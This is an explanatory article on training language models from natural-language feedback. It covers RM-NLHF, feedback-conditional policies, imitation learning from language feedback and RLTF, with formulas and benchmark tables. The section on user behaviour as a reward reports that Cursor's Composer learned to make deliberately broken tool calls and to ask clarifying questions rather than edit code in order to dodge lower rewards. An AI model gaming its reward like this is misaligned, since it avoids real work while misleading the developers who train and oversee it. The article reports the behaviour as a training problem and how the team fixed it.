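*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct choice came with a flawed critique: 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. In one example, a model picked the better of two accounts of the French Revolution because of its structure and called both accurate. The human reviewer had preferred the same account because the other contained historical errors. In mathematics, by contrast, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning.

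Their method, RM-NLHF, also rewards the judge for giving the right reasons. A second language model extracts the main arguments from the judge's critique and from a human's critique of the same answers. It then measures their overlap with an *F1 score*, which is high only if the judge makes most of the human's points and adds few others. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the choice is right} \end{cases}$$

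where *R*_process is 1 if the overlap exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much the reasons count. The human comment ends up as a single yes or no, but it still makes the reward more accurate. When the team asked GPT-5-mini directly whether 49 critiques were sound, it was right about 49% of them. When it compared their main points with the human critiques, it was right about 86%.

Human critiques are scarce, so the team trains another model to predict the reward for examples without them. They keep updating this model during training because it otherwise becomes less accurate as the judge's critiques change.

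With the extra reward, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without it. The published average is 64.8%, which matches the mean of only six of the seven. The judge's critiques also became more specific, using words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often and "clear" and "comprehensive" less often. Other models preferred answers from a policy trained with this judge in 52% of comparisons, and answers from a policy trained with the ordinary judge in 39%.

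A rival group, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), found almost no benefit from RM-NLHF over ordinary training in *EnGRICH*. They trained judges both ways on the same 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which had human critiques. With Qwen3-4B, RM-NLHF averaged 66.3% and ordinary training 65.9%. With Gemma3-12B, RM-NLHF averaged 67.2% and ordinary training 67.4%.

Li and colleagues argue that RM-NLHF wastes the detail in human critiques by reducing them to a score. Their own method lists the points a good critique should cover and labels each as matched, missing or incorrect. The labels produce a score, but when all the judge's choices on an example are wrong, it also receives them as text and tries again. This method averaged 69.2% with Qwen and 70.3% with Gemma. With Gemma, removing the score lowered the average by 2.2 points, while removing the attempts guided by text lowered it by 1.0. The text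 had fewer chances to help, since the judge received it only when all its choices were wrong.

### What the number leaves out

Luo and colleagues name three problems with reducing comments to numbers: lost information, ambiguity and uneven scales.

One paper illustrates the lost information with two answers, one correct but redundant and the other compact but full of typos. Both might get a reward of 0.8, although they need different corrections. Information is also lost when many good answers reach the top score, because the reward no longer distinguishes them, even if the judge's comments still do.

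Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, estimate the most information each kind of feedback could contain. A score from 1 to 10 has ten possible values. A text of 1,024 tokens has 150,000 possibilities for each token, if that is the size of the vocabulary:

$$\log_2 10 \approx 3.3 \text{ bits} \qquad\qquad 1{,}024 \times \log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17{,}600 \text{ bits}$$

The upper limit on the information text can carry is over 5,000 times as high as for a scalar reward. Ye and colleagues, who train on such text directly, caution that this is a theoretical maximum and doesn't measure usable information. Nearly all possible texts would be gibberish, and real comments are repetitive. They also accept that one bit is enough to record the outcome of a task that is simply right or wrong.

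A scalar reward's limited capacity is only part of the problem. The user's comment on the cover letter contains three judgements, and if each is a yes or a no, the eight combinations would fit on a ten-point scale. A developer could decide that 6 stands for "accurate, stiff and too long", but the policy gradient would still treat 6 as slightly better than 5. Text can direct a correction to the letter's opening if the training method uses the meaning of the words.

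Feedback can be ambiguous before training starts. "I'm so happy" may refer to the letter or to the interview it led to. Scoring "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" as 0.5 would record the user's doubt as a judgment that the answer was mediocre. Developers can discard unclear comments, as Wang and colleagues did with partly fulfilled principles in RLBFF, but the remaining data is less typical of what users write, though cleaner.

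Uneven reward scales matter when developers train a model on several kinds of task together. Luo and colleagues point out that positive feedback is much easier to earn on a simple maths problem than on a difficult program, which biases training. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, removes differences in average reward but leaves differences in spread. Suppose half the letters in one group get 0.7 and half get 0.9, while half the programs in another get 1 for passing their tests and half get 0 for failing. The letters' advantages are ±0.1 and the programs' are ±0.5, so the programs have five times as much influence on the update.

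Dividing by the standard deviation makes both ±1. But if a judge randomly scores equally good letters 0.79 or 0.81, their advantages also become ±1, so noise in the judge's scores has as much influence as whether a program works.

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba tried giving RM-NLHF's extra reward only to the examples that had human critiques. The resulting judge did worse than one trained on correct choices alone. They attribute this to conflicting reward signals.

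### User behaviour as a reward

Developers can also base rewards on what users do with an answer instead of what they say about it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor does this with Composer, the coding model in its programming tool. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of the model and converts their responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the current version.

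Cursor justifies the method by arguing that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest and come from the company's own test, for which it reports no margins of error. The measures are at least close to what users want, since people tend to keep code that works.

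Behaviour is an even less precise signal than a comment. A programmer may delete an edit because it was wrong or because the plan changed, and the deletion looks the same in both cases. According to Jackson and colleagues, this signal is so noisy that training needs large batches.

The model also learned to exploit the reward, a problem known as *reward hacking*. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. A broken call on a difficult task therefore avoided a negative reward, and Composer began to make such calls deliberately until the team counted them as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a lower score by not writing code. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. The team noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

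Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are less likely to go unchallenged in real use, because people trying to get work done will object. That is true only if the reward reflects their objections. In the clarifying-questions case, the reward caused the problem, and the team found it by monitoring how often the model edited code.

### Why developers still use a number

A weighted rubric states how much a lively opening matters compared with length. The applicant can object that a weight of 0.7 is too much for the opening, and the developer can calculate before training that the weights would rank an inaccurate letter above an accurate one. If the model is instead trained directly on comments from one reviewer who wants more detail and another who wants a shorter letter, training determines the balance between them, and nobody can look it up afterwards.

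Scores are also easier to audit when they come from separate criteria. A reviewer can check each yes or no against the letter, and RLBFF's quotations show which part of a human comment supports each verdict. Cursor's team could fix reward hacks because it could trace them to particular rules. An overall rating from a judge is harder to inspect, even if the judge had a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with this implicit version, so developers may have to choose between performance and transparency.

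A number also gives training a defined objective, and developers can test on new prompts whether the reward has risen. If it rises while people's opinion of the answers gets worse, developers need to correct the reward. Numbers are easy to combine as well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work that used verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either type alone.

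A developer who keeps the original comments can revise the score later by changing the weights or extracting new criteria, or can train on the comments themselves.

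## Training a model to answer to a description of the wanted feedback

A short but stiff cover letter and a lively but overlong one can earn the same reward, even though the comments on them would differ. Luo and colleagues use this difference by putting the comment in the prompt. Their model, which they call a *feedback-conditional policy*, learns to write the stiff letter when given the comment "accurate and short, but stiff" and the lively one when given "lively, but too long".

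During training, someone reads an answer and then comments on it. In use, the user chooses the comment first, such as "accurate, short and lively", and the model writes an answer based on it.

### The target

Let π_ref(y | x) be the original model's probability of giving answer *y* to task *x*, and p(c | x, y) the probability that the feedback provider (whoever or whatever writes the comments) reacts to that answer with comment *c*. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular answer lies behind a particular comment:

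$$P(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y')}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so an answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times its chance of receiving the comment. Suppose the model can write only three cover letters, and the comment is praise.

| Letter | Original probability | Chance of praise | Product | Probability given praise |
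|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.29 |
| Decent | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.52 |
| Excellent | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.19 |

The products add up to 0.24, so the original model's letters get praise 24% of the time. With the new probabilities, that would rise to 46%. The excellent letter becomes almost four times as likely, but it is still less likely than the decent one because it started out so rare.

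Luo and colleagues prove that this target also solves a familiar problem with a scalar reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log p(c \mid x, y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A scalar reward could define the same target, although the training procedure never computes one. That reward is the logarithm of the chance of praise, which is −0.11 for the excellent letter and −2.30 for the dull one. If a check always praises right answers and never praises wrong ones, the target excludes every wrong answer and keeps the right ones in their original proportions.

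### Why ordinary supervised training is enough

Nobody can calculate the probability that a user will type a given sentence about a given letter. One can only show the user the letter and observe the response. This rules out maximising the formula above directly, and it determines the direction in which to measure the KL divergence between the trained model π_θ and the target.

Maximising the formula is equivalent to minimising the divergence with the model first, known as *reverse* KL, which requires the unknown probability. *Forward* KL puts the target first:

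$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[\log P(y \mid x, c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second average, the log-probability that the model assigns to answers drawn from the target. This is *maximum likelihood*, the objective of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

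It still requires answers drawn from the target. Picking a comment and then searching for an answer that would have drawn it is hard, but writing an answer and then asking for a comment produces the same distribution of pairs:

$$P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,p(c \mid x, y)$$

If the original model writes 1,000 letters, about 700 are dull, 250 decent and 50 excellent. About 240 of the 1,000 earn praise, and 125 of those (52%) are decent. A model trained to predict which letter follows praise will learn the right probabilities without anyone calculating them.

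The equation holds only if the developer doesn't filter the comments. This is why the method trains on criticism as well as praise. A stiff letter is still useful as an example of what "stiff" means.

### The two stages

The first stage is *offline*, which means that all the answers come from the original model.

1. The model writes answers to each task.
2. The feedback provider comments on them.
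3. The developer puts each comment before its task, between two special markers, and trains the model to reproduce the answer.

The second stage is *online*, so the answers come from the model as it changes.

1. The developer draws a praising comment from a pool and puts it before a task.
2. The current model writes several answers.
3. The feedback provider comments on what the model actually wrote.
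4. The developer swaps the praise for the fresh comment and trains on the result as before.
5. The updated model starts the next round.

The swap in step 4 ensures that the model trains on feedback that fits what it wrote. If it writes a stiff letter when the prompt asked for a lively one, the fresh comment describes the letter as stiff, and the model learns from it as another example of stiffness. Hübotter and colleagues relate such policies to *goal relabelling* in reinforcement learning, where an agent that misses its goal learns how to reach the place where it ended up.

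The effect compounds over repeated rounds. If the model learned perfectly and the praise always used the same words, a second round would multiply the new probabilities by the chances of praise again, giving 0.06, 0.57 and 0.37. A third would give 0.01, 0.46 and 0.53, making the excellent letter the most likely for the first time.

### How far praise can move a model

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses the same Bayesian update for models that imitate their own successful attempts. If one treats a whole answer as a single choice, his result is

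$$\frac{\rho_{\text{new}} - \rho_{\text{old}}}{\rho_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\rho_{\text{old}}^2}$$

where *q* is an answer's chance of success and ρ the model's overall success rate. For the three letters, the variance is 0.052 and the old rate 0.24, so the formula gives a relative gain of 91%, which is the rise from 24% to 46%.

Exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, because a variance can't be negative, but it may barely raise it. In Russo's example, a model chooses evenly between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success raises its overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, although always choosing the better option would give 50.5%. Conditioning on praise from a polite reviewer who praises nearly every letter would have a similarly small effect. Russo's analysis assumes exact conditioning and leaves out most of the errors of real training,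 where data is limited and the model is imperfect.

Conditioning also does little for rare answers. When 24% of answers receive praise, conditioning on praise can make an answer at most about four times as likely in one round. An excellent letter that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts would then appear at most once in 2,400.

Luo and colleagues hope that language will let a model combine kinds of feedback it has seen separately, just as image generators can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after seeing only captions about bananas and captions about surfers. A model that has seen "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong" might write good code when prompted with "correct and fast", even if it has hardly ever earned that comment. This is the most interesting argument for training on the comments instead of reducing them to scores, but the main experiments don't isolate this effect, because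 the praise in the prompts comes from comments on answers the model had already written.

Praise is also only a proxy for quality. Russo gives an example with 100 options, of which 99 average 0.5 but vary widely, and one averages 0.9 with little variation. Conditioning on a fairly high result favours the steady option, but conditioning on an extremely high one favours the variable ones, which lowers the average result. Asking for "the best letter I have ever read" might likewise encourage risky jokes that most employers would dislike.

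Russo shows that when the model takes one training step on its successes before sampling again, the step points in the same direction as the policy gradient for a reward of 1 or 0. If every comment in the online stage were simply "good" or "bad", training on the answers marked "good" would therefore be ordinary reinforcement learning. Any advantage over a scalar reward has to come from information in the comments beyond good or bad, or from the answers marked "bad", which also train the model.

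### From returns to comments

Conditioning on a wanted result is older than language-model feedback. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) traces *return-conditioned* learning to two papers from 2019. The model learns from recorded behaviour to predict actions given the *return*, the total reward that followed. When using the model, the developer asks for a high return. The approach became popular because other methods for learning from recordings were hard to tune. It suits predictable environments and recordings of near-expert behaviour. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same Bayes' rule to write its target, with a return in place of the comment. The return can be a list of numbers, one for each objective, so these methods could already represent several qualities separately before they used words.

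Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put feedback into the prompt as words. They turned human ratings into sequences with a worse answer labelled "Bad" followed by a better one labelled "Good". They trained the model to predict only the words of the answers. After training, they ended the prompt with "Good". The two answers were often similar, so the model could copy the first during training. To discourage this, they randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens.

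In a comparison of summaries, 75 human raters preferred Chain of Hindsight 45% of the time and reinforcement learning from human feedback 31% of the time, with the rest ties. Raters also preferred it, by 42% to 30%, over a simpler method that put a single feedback label before each answer. But the feedback was worded using templates, so it contained little more information than the ratings did.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the feedback-conditional policy. Its method, ALT, already alternates between sampling answers conditioned on the wanted feedback and relabelling them. For summaries of Reddit posts, ALT sorted answers into five levels by a reward model's score and named the levels from "Excellent" to "Horrible". An earlier method, Quark, uses the same kind of levels but marks them with new tokens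 that have no prior meaning. When GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with those of a model trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, it preferred ALT's half the time and Quark's 36% of the time. Both methods received five levels of the same score, so the meaning of the words seems to have helped.

ALT did worse when the feedback was free-form comments written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. It beat the Proximal Policy Optimization model only 33% of the time, and it beat the model it started from 51% of the time, which is almost no improvement.

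### Results on reasoning tasks

A year later, Luo and colleagues successfully used free-form comments for training on tasks where scalar rewards work best. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on mathematics problems and separately on general reasoning questions. GPT-5-nano wrote the comments in the style of a professional reviewer and scored each answer from 0 to 10. They compared their method with GRPO on those scores and with *rejection sampling*, which fine-tunes the model only on its correct answers.

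| Training | Mathematics (5 tests) | General reasoning (3 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The feedback-conditional policy's lead over GRPO in mathematics is best treated as a tie. The policy scored higher on three of the five tests and lower on two. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, and solving one more of them in every run would raise the five-test average by 0.7 points.

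In mathematics, the online stage accounts for 9.9 of the 11.7 points gained. Luo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works because the model interacts with its environment, and that the scalar reward is incidental. The table is consistent with that, since both methods did well once the model trained on its own newly generated answers.

The trained model's answers depend on the comment in its prompt. On MATH-500, it scored 68.5% after a praising comment and 17.1% after a harshly critical one. When the comment mentioned unnecessary code, 74.3% of the model's answers contained code, compared with 22.7% after plain praise. The standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored between 76% and 78% regardless of the comment, so the sensitivity comes from the training.

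Most of the 51-point gap comes from the model doing worse when prompted with criticism. The untrained model scored 63.8%, so prompting with praise added less than five points. Exact conditioning would do far better, because GPT-5-nano's comments usually showed whether the final answer was right, and conditioning exactly on "correct" would remove every wrong answer to any problem the model can sometimes solve. The trained model can't do this, because a prompt describing the answer as correct doesn't contain the answer. It is much easier for the model to write a response that fits a comment like "incoherent and incomplete".

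### What changes the result

The 38.7% depends on how the developers ran the online stage. In their default setup, with 512 problems and one update per round, the model reached 35.3%, about three points below GRPO. It reached 38.7% with 2,048 problems and four updates per round.

Replacing the reviewer's comments in the default setup with colloquial ones in the style of a user lowered the score by 2.5 points, to 32.8%. That is still 5.8 points above the untrained model, and Luo and colleagues take it as a sign that cheap user comments are good enough to train on. But GPT-5-nano, which simulated the users, saw the correct answer before writing their comments, whereas real users who ask for help with a maths problem seldom know it. One simulated user remarks that the result "matches the number I was expecting".

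The reviewer's comments were also unusual because GPT-5-nano was instructed to describe the answer using only adjectives and adverbs, and never to mention where it went wrong or how it could improve. A typical comment was that an answer was correct and clear but slightly verbose. Such comments are closer to ALT's preset phrases than to an editor's notes, which may partly explain why they worked when GPT-3.5-Turbo's hadn't. The experiments therefore don't show whether the method can use the most informative feedback, such as a comment that identifies the faulty line.

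This also affects the comparison with *critique fine-tuning*, which reverses the task by giving the model a problem and an answer and training it to write the comment. On the same data, this method scored 9.1% in mathematics, far below the untrained model. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that critique fine-tuning can work well with detailed critiques. Here the comments were only a sentence or two of adjectives, and learning to write them is poor preparation for solving equations. The result is good evidence that the feedback-conditional policy works better with vague comments, but it doesn't show which method is better when the comments are good.

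### Does it need a verifier?

Luo and colleagues say their method matches scalar training "without relying on verifiers, scalar conversion, or data filtering". This is true of the training objective, which contains only answers and comments, but their experiments relied on all three.

The offline stage began with eight answers to each problem. The team discarded problems on which all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, then kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining problem for comment. This selection required checking the answers for correctness. GPT-5-nano had the reference answer in its prompt and compared the model's result with it, so the model received the verifier's verdict in words. The team also used GPT-5-nano's scalar scores to choose the praising comments for the pool.

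GRPO's 38.4% came from training on the judge's scores from 0 to 10, so it allows a fair comparison of verbal and numerical feedback from the same source, but not a comparison with RLVR. These maths problems have known answers, and GRPO with an exact check might have scored higher or lower.

During training, the scores that the judge, GPT-5-nano, gave the feedback-conditional policy fell behind those it gave GRPO, while accuracy stayed about equal. Luo and colleagues interpret this as resistance to reward hacking. The gap does suggest that GRPO was learning to raise its scores in ways unrelated to correctness, though this didn't reduce its accuracy in this experiment.

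Nobody could sort cover letters into correct and incorrect before asking for comments on them. The derivation doesn't require this step, so a developer could skip it, but the published results don't include a run without it.

### When "concise" shortens every answer

Some comments make the online stage unstable. When the pool of praise included remarks such as "concise", the model's answers became shorter and shorter.

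Luo and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. The prompt asks for a concise solution, the model writes a short one, and the reviewer calls it concise. Training then ties the word more closely to short answers, and the next round starts with the newly trained model. "Concise" has no fixed length, so the answers can keep getting shorter. The effect compounds as it does with praise for the excellent letter. If a shorter answer is only 10% more likely to be called concise than a longer one, 30 perfect rounds would multiply the odds in its favour by about 17.

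Developers can see the problem during training because the average answer length falls steadily and the training loss fluctuates instead of settling. When the team removed the comments about length from the pool, answers grew longer over time, as they do under GRPO, and the loss became steadier.

Removing these comments is a reasonable fix for mathematics, where longer reasoning tends to help. It works less well for the cover letter, because the user wanted a shorter one. A word counter could set a limit there, but that would bring back a scalar check for one of the three qualities. Other relative words, such as "lively" or "confident", might also push the model to an extreme, and their effects are harder to plot than length.

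### The praise stays in the prompt

In all the tests of the feedback-conditional policy, Luo and colleagues began the prompt with a sentence of praise, drawn at random from the pool for each question, such as "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion". Because the praise is generic, a developer could add it automatically, so users wouldn't have to write it.

Even so, training teaches the model to associate good behaviour with praise, and the published scores don't show how much of that behaviour remains when the praise is absent. Luo and colleagues propose future work that would use an empty comment as a neutral condition, so that the same model could also train on verifiable rewards.

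The advantage of keeping the condition is that the user can change it. An applicant to a law firm and an applicant to a theatre could ask the same model for responses that would earn different kinds of praise.

Several later methods, including those of Song and colleagues, use feedback in training but aim for a model that needs no added text. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) still samples answers with a comment in the prompt, but the comment is about the model's own first draft, and training uses the revised answers to improve the model's answers when no comment is given. *More Than a Score* does much the same for recommendations, using a simulated user that comments only during training.

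## Training on answers revised after feedback

A user who calls a cover letter stiff usually wants a better letter, and a model with that comment in its prompt can often write one. The second letter is then an example of what the model should have written the first time. Developers can train on it in four steps:

1. The model answers a task.
2. A feedback provider comments on the answer.
3. The model writes a revised answer, with the task, the first answer and the comment in its prompt.
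4. The developer pairs the revised answer with the task alone and trains the model to give it.

Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy still has praise in its prompt when people use it. Here the prompt no longer contains the comment by step 4, so the model is trained directly to perform without feedback. In step 3, the model acts as a feedback-conditioned teacher by writing a complete new answer, whereas some other methods use the comment to score the tokens of the original answer.

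### Imitation learning from language feedback

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call this procedure *imitation learning from language feedback* (ILF). They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, extending their unpublished work from 2022. For each of 5,000 posts, a version of GPT-3 wrote a summary, and a paid annotator described its most important shortcoming in free text. The model then wrote five revisions. The team asked the model whether each revision incorporated the comment, and kept the one for which it gave "Yes" the highest probability. They then fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write the chosen summaries from the posts alone.

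The justification starts from an ideal distribution in which better summaries are more likely:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(x, y)\big)$$

R is the quality of summary *y* for post *x*, and a larger β concentrates the distribution on the best summaries. Nobody can sample from this distribution, so the method samples revisions instead. Correcting for the difference requires weighting each revision by p\*/q, where q is the probability that answering, commenting and revising produce that summary. That probability is unknown, because it depends on everything an annotator might have written. Scheurer and colleagues assume that q is the same for every revision, which can't be literally true but is needed to calculate the weights. They also make β so large that only the best revision counts, so the method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on one summary per post.

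The selection step added little. In human comparisons, the chosen revision beat a randomly picked one 56% of the time, while the longest one did so 65% of the time. The 2022 version instead chose the revision whose text was most similar to the comment. That rule worked when the researchers wrote all the comments themselves, but it did no better than chance with comments from many annotators.

The method also needs a model that can revise. In a preliminary test, Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence. The model with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the model with 6.7 billion and 1.7% for the model with 1 billion.

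Fine-tuning on the revisions worked at least as well as fine-tuning on summaries that the annotators wrote themselves. The best results came from adding a scalar reward. The team trained a reward model on annotators' choices between pairs of summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model. Human evaluators preferred the selected summaries to the human-written ones 50.8% of the time, which was a good result for 2023, though it doesn't measure the quality of the model's first answer.

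### Learning from failed revisions too

In ILF, a revision that the developer rejects has no effect on the model. Song and colleagues (ICML 2026) use reinforcement learning so that failed revisions also affect the model. They call their setting *reinforcement learning from text feedback* (RLTF) and propose two methods for it.

The first is a form of self-distillation in which the model learns from whole answers that the teacher has written, not from the teacher's probabilities for each token. Let *x* be the task, *y*₀ the first answer, *c* the critique and *y*₁ the revision. The update is

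$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\, y_0,\, c)}\big[A(y_1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\big]$$

The model writes the revision with the critique in its prompt, but the gradient changes the revision's probability given only the task. The advantage A depends on a scalar reward for the revision, so the method still needs scalar rewards in addition to critiques.

Training also includes ordinary reinforcement learning on both the first answer and the revision, which makes the model better at using critiques and therefore a better teacher. This reinforcement learning credits the first answer with its own reward and the revision's.

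A revised answer often refers to the mistake it corrects, which would make no sense to a user who never saw the first attempt. The revision prompt therefore includes an instruction to write a fresh solution without mentioning the critique or the earlier answer.

### What to compare a revision with

GRPO would normally subtract the group's mean reward from each revision's reward. Suppose the model gets two of eight first answers right, and every revision is right. The revisions' mean reward is 1, so each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though the critiques corrected every mistake. Song and colleagues instead subtract the mean reward of the first answers, which is 0.25, so each revision gets an advantage of 0.75.

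Better critiques would make this problem worse with the usual baseline. If 95% of revisions succeed, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain only correct revisions and so provide no signal. With the first-answer baseline, the signal disappears only when the first answers no longer need correcting.

A third option is to compare each revision's reward with that of the first answer it came from. Song and colleagues decided against this because a single reward is a noisier baseline than a group's mean. This comparison would also give an advantage of zero whenever both answers were right, even if the revision was a useful example.

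The first-answer baseline has another consequence. If *p*₀ is the success rate of the first answers and *p*₁ that of the revisions, the average update is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y_1) - p_1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\big] \;+\; (p_1 - p_0)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\big]$$

The first term favours right revisions over wrong ones. The second trains the model to imitate all revisions, as supervised fine-tuning would, with a strength equal to the improvement in success rate from the first answers to the revisions. In the example, the first term is zero and the second has a strength of 0.75. The imitation weakens as the success rate of the first answers approaches that of the revisions. If the critiques made answers worse, the second term would push the model away from the revisions.

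### Why the exact correction fails

The goal is to raise the success rate of first answers, but the samples are revisions, which come from a different distribution. The standard correction is to multiply each sample by an *importance weight*:

$$w(y_1) = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c)}$$

The denominator cancels the probability of the model writing the revision. The weighted average then exactly equals the policy gradient for first answers, provided that the model could still write any of its possible first answers when given the critique.

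This is correct in theory but impractical for long texts, because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If the average token is only 2% less likely without the critique, each ratio is 0.98, and an answer of 500 tokens has a weight of

$$0.98^{500} \approx 0.00004$$

With ratios of 1.02, the weight would be about 20,000, so a few answers would dominate each batch. On AIME 2024 problems, Song and colleagues measured an average difference of 142 between the two log-probabilities of an answer, which corresponds to a factor of about 10⁶².

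Developers often clip such ratios to keep them close to 1. Song and colleagues tried two forms of clipping, and training was unstable with both. They therefore dropped the weights and accepted the resulting bias, which worked better in their experiments than either form of clipping.

The bias may be part of why the method works. The exact weight is smallest for revisions that the model would almost never have written unaided, which are the ones it can learn the most from. With exact weights and unlimited samples, the critiques would not change the direction of the update, which would be the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning on first answers. Without the weights, the model learns to imitate answers that it could write only with help, but even a small update is no longer guaranteed to raise the expected reward.

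Song and colleagues also tested rejection sampling, which imitates correct revisions and ignores incorrect ones, much like ILF. On a logic puzzle and on MATH-500, it did worse than their method. It also did worse than a version that subtracted the revisions' own mean reward, which suggests that failed revisions are worth learning from.

### Predicting the critique

The second method, *feedback modelling*, trains the model to predict what the critic will write about an answer. The extra loss is the negative log-probability of the critique:

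$$\ell = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

The developer adds this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning on first answers and revisions, with a weight of 0.2. The loss treats the answer *y* as fixed, so the model can't reduce it by writing answers that are easier to criticise.

This resembles critique fine-tuning, which did badly when Luo and colleagues tested it, but here the model keeps practising solving problems while it learns to predict critiques. The critiques are also much more informative, with up to 200 words about specific mistakes.

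It is less obvious why predicting criticism should improve the answers themselves. Song and colleagues offer an explanation based on how little a model learns from rare successes. Suppose a share ε of its answers succeeds. For any direction in which the parameters could move, the ratio of signal to noise in a single rollout's gradient is at most

$$\text{SNR} \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Estimating even the sign of the gradient in that direction then takes on the order of 1/ε rollouts, which is about 17 at a success rate of 5.8% and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

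The second problem is that successful answers may carry information about only a few of the internal features the model needs, and more rollouts don't solve it. Failed answers get critiques too. To predict that a critic will object to step 3 of an answer, the model has to represent what is wrong with that step, and it can use the same features when it writes solutions.

Song and colleagues prove a limited version of this claim. Their proof covers a simplified model early in training, while the answers still come from the original policy. It assumes that the critiques contain information about the features that rewards neglect, and shows that training on critiques then changes those features. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that the answers improve, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

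A model that can predict critiques can also critique its own answers and revise them when in use. Song and colleagues tested up to five rounds of this. In mathematics, rewarding the model for self-critiques that led to correct revisions made little difference, but adding the critique-prediction loss improved the revised answers substantially. The gains levelled off after a few rounds. This benefit is separate from a better first answer, because each round requires more computation.

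### Results on first answers

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using critiques from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used three kinds of puzzle, two sets of maths problems and a collection of stories. In *Knights and Knaves*, the model works out which of five people always tell the truth and which always lie. In *Binary Matrix*, it finds the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, and in *Shortest Path*, it finds a route around obstacles. They generated 20,000 puzzles of each kind and kept 200 for testing.

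The table gives scores for first answers, produced with only the task in the prompt. "Two-turn" GRPO trains on both first answers and revisions made after critiques, but uses neither of the new methods. The names in brackets are the maths training sets.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Two-turn GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
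| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (stories, 1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
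| WritingBench (1–10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

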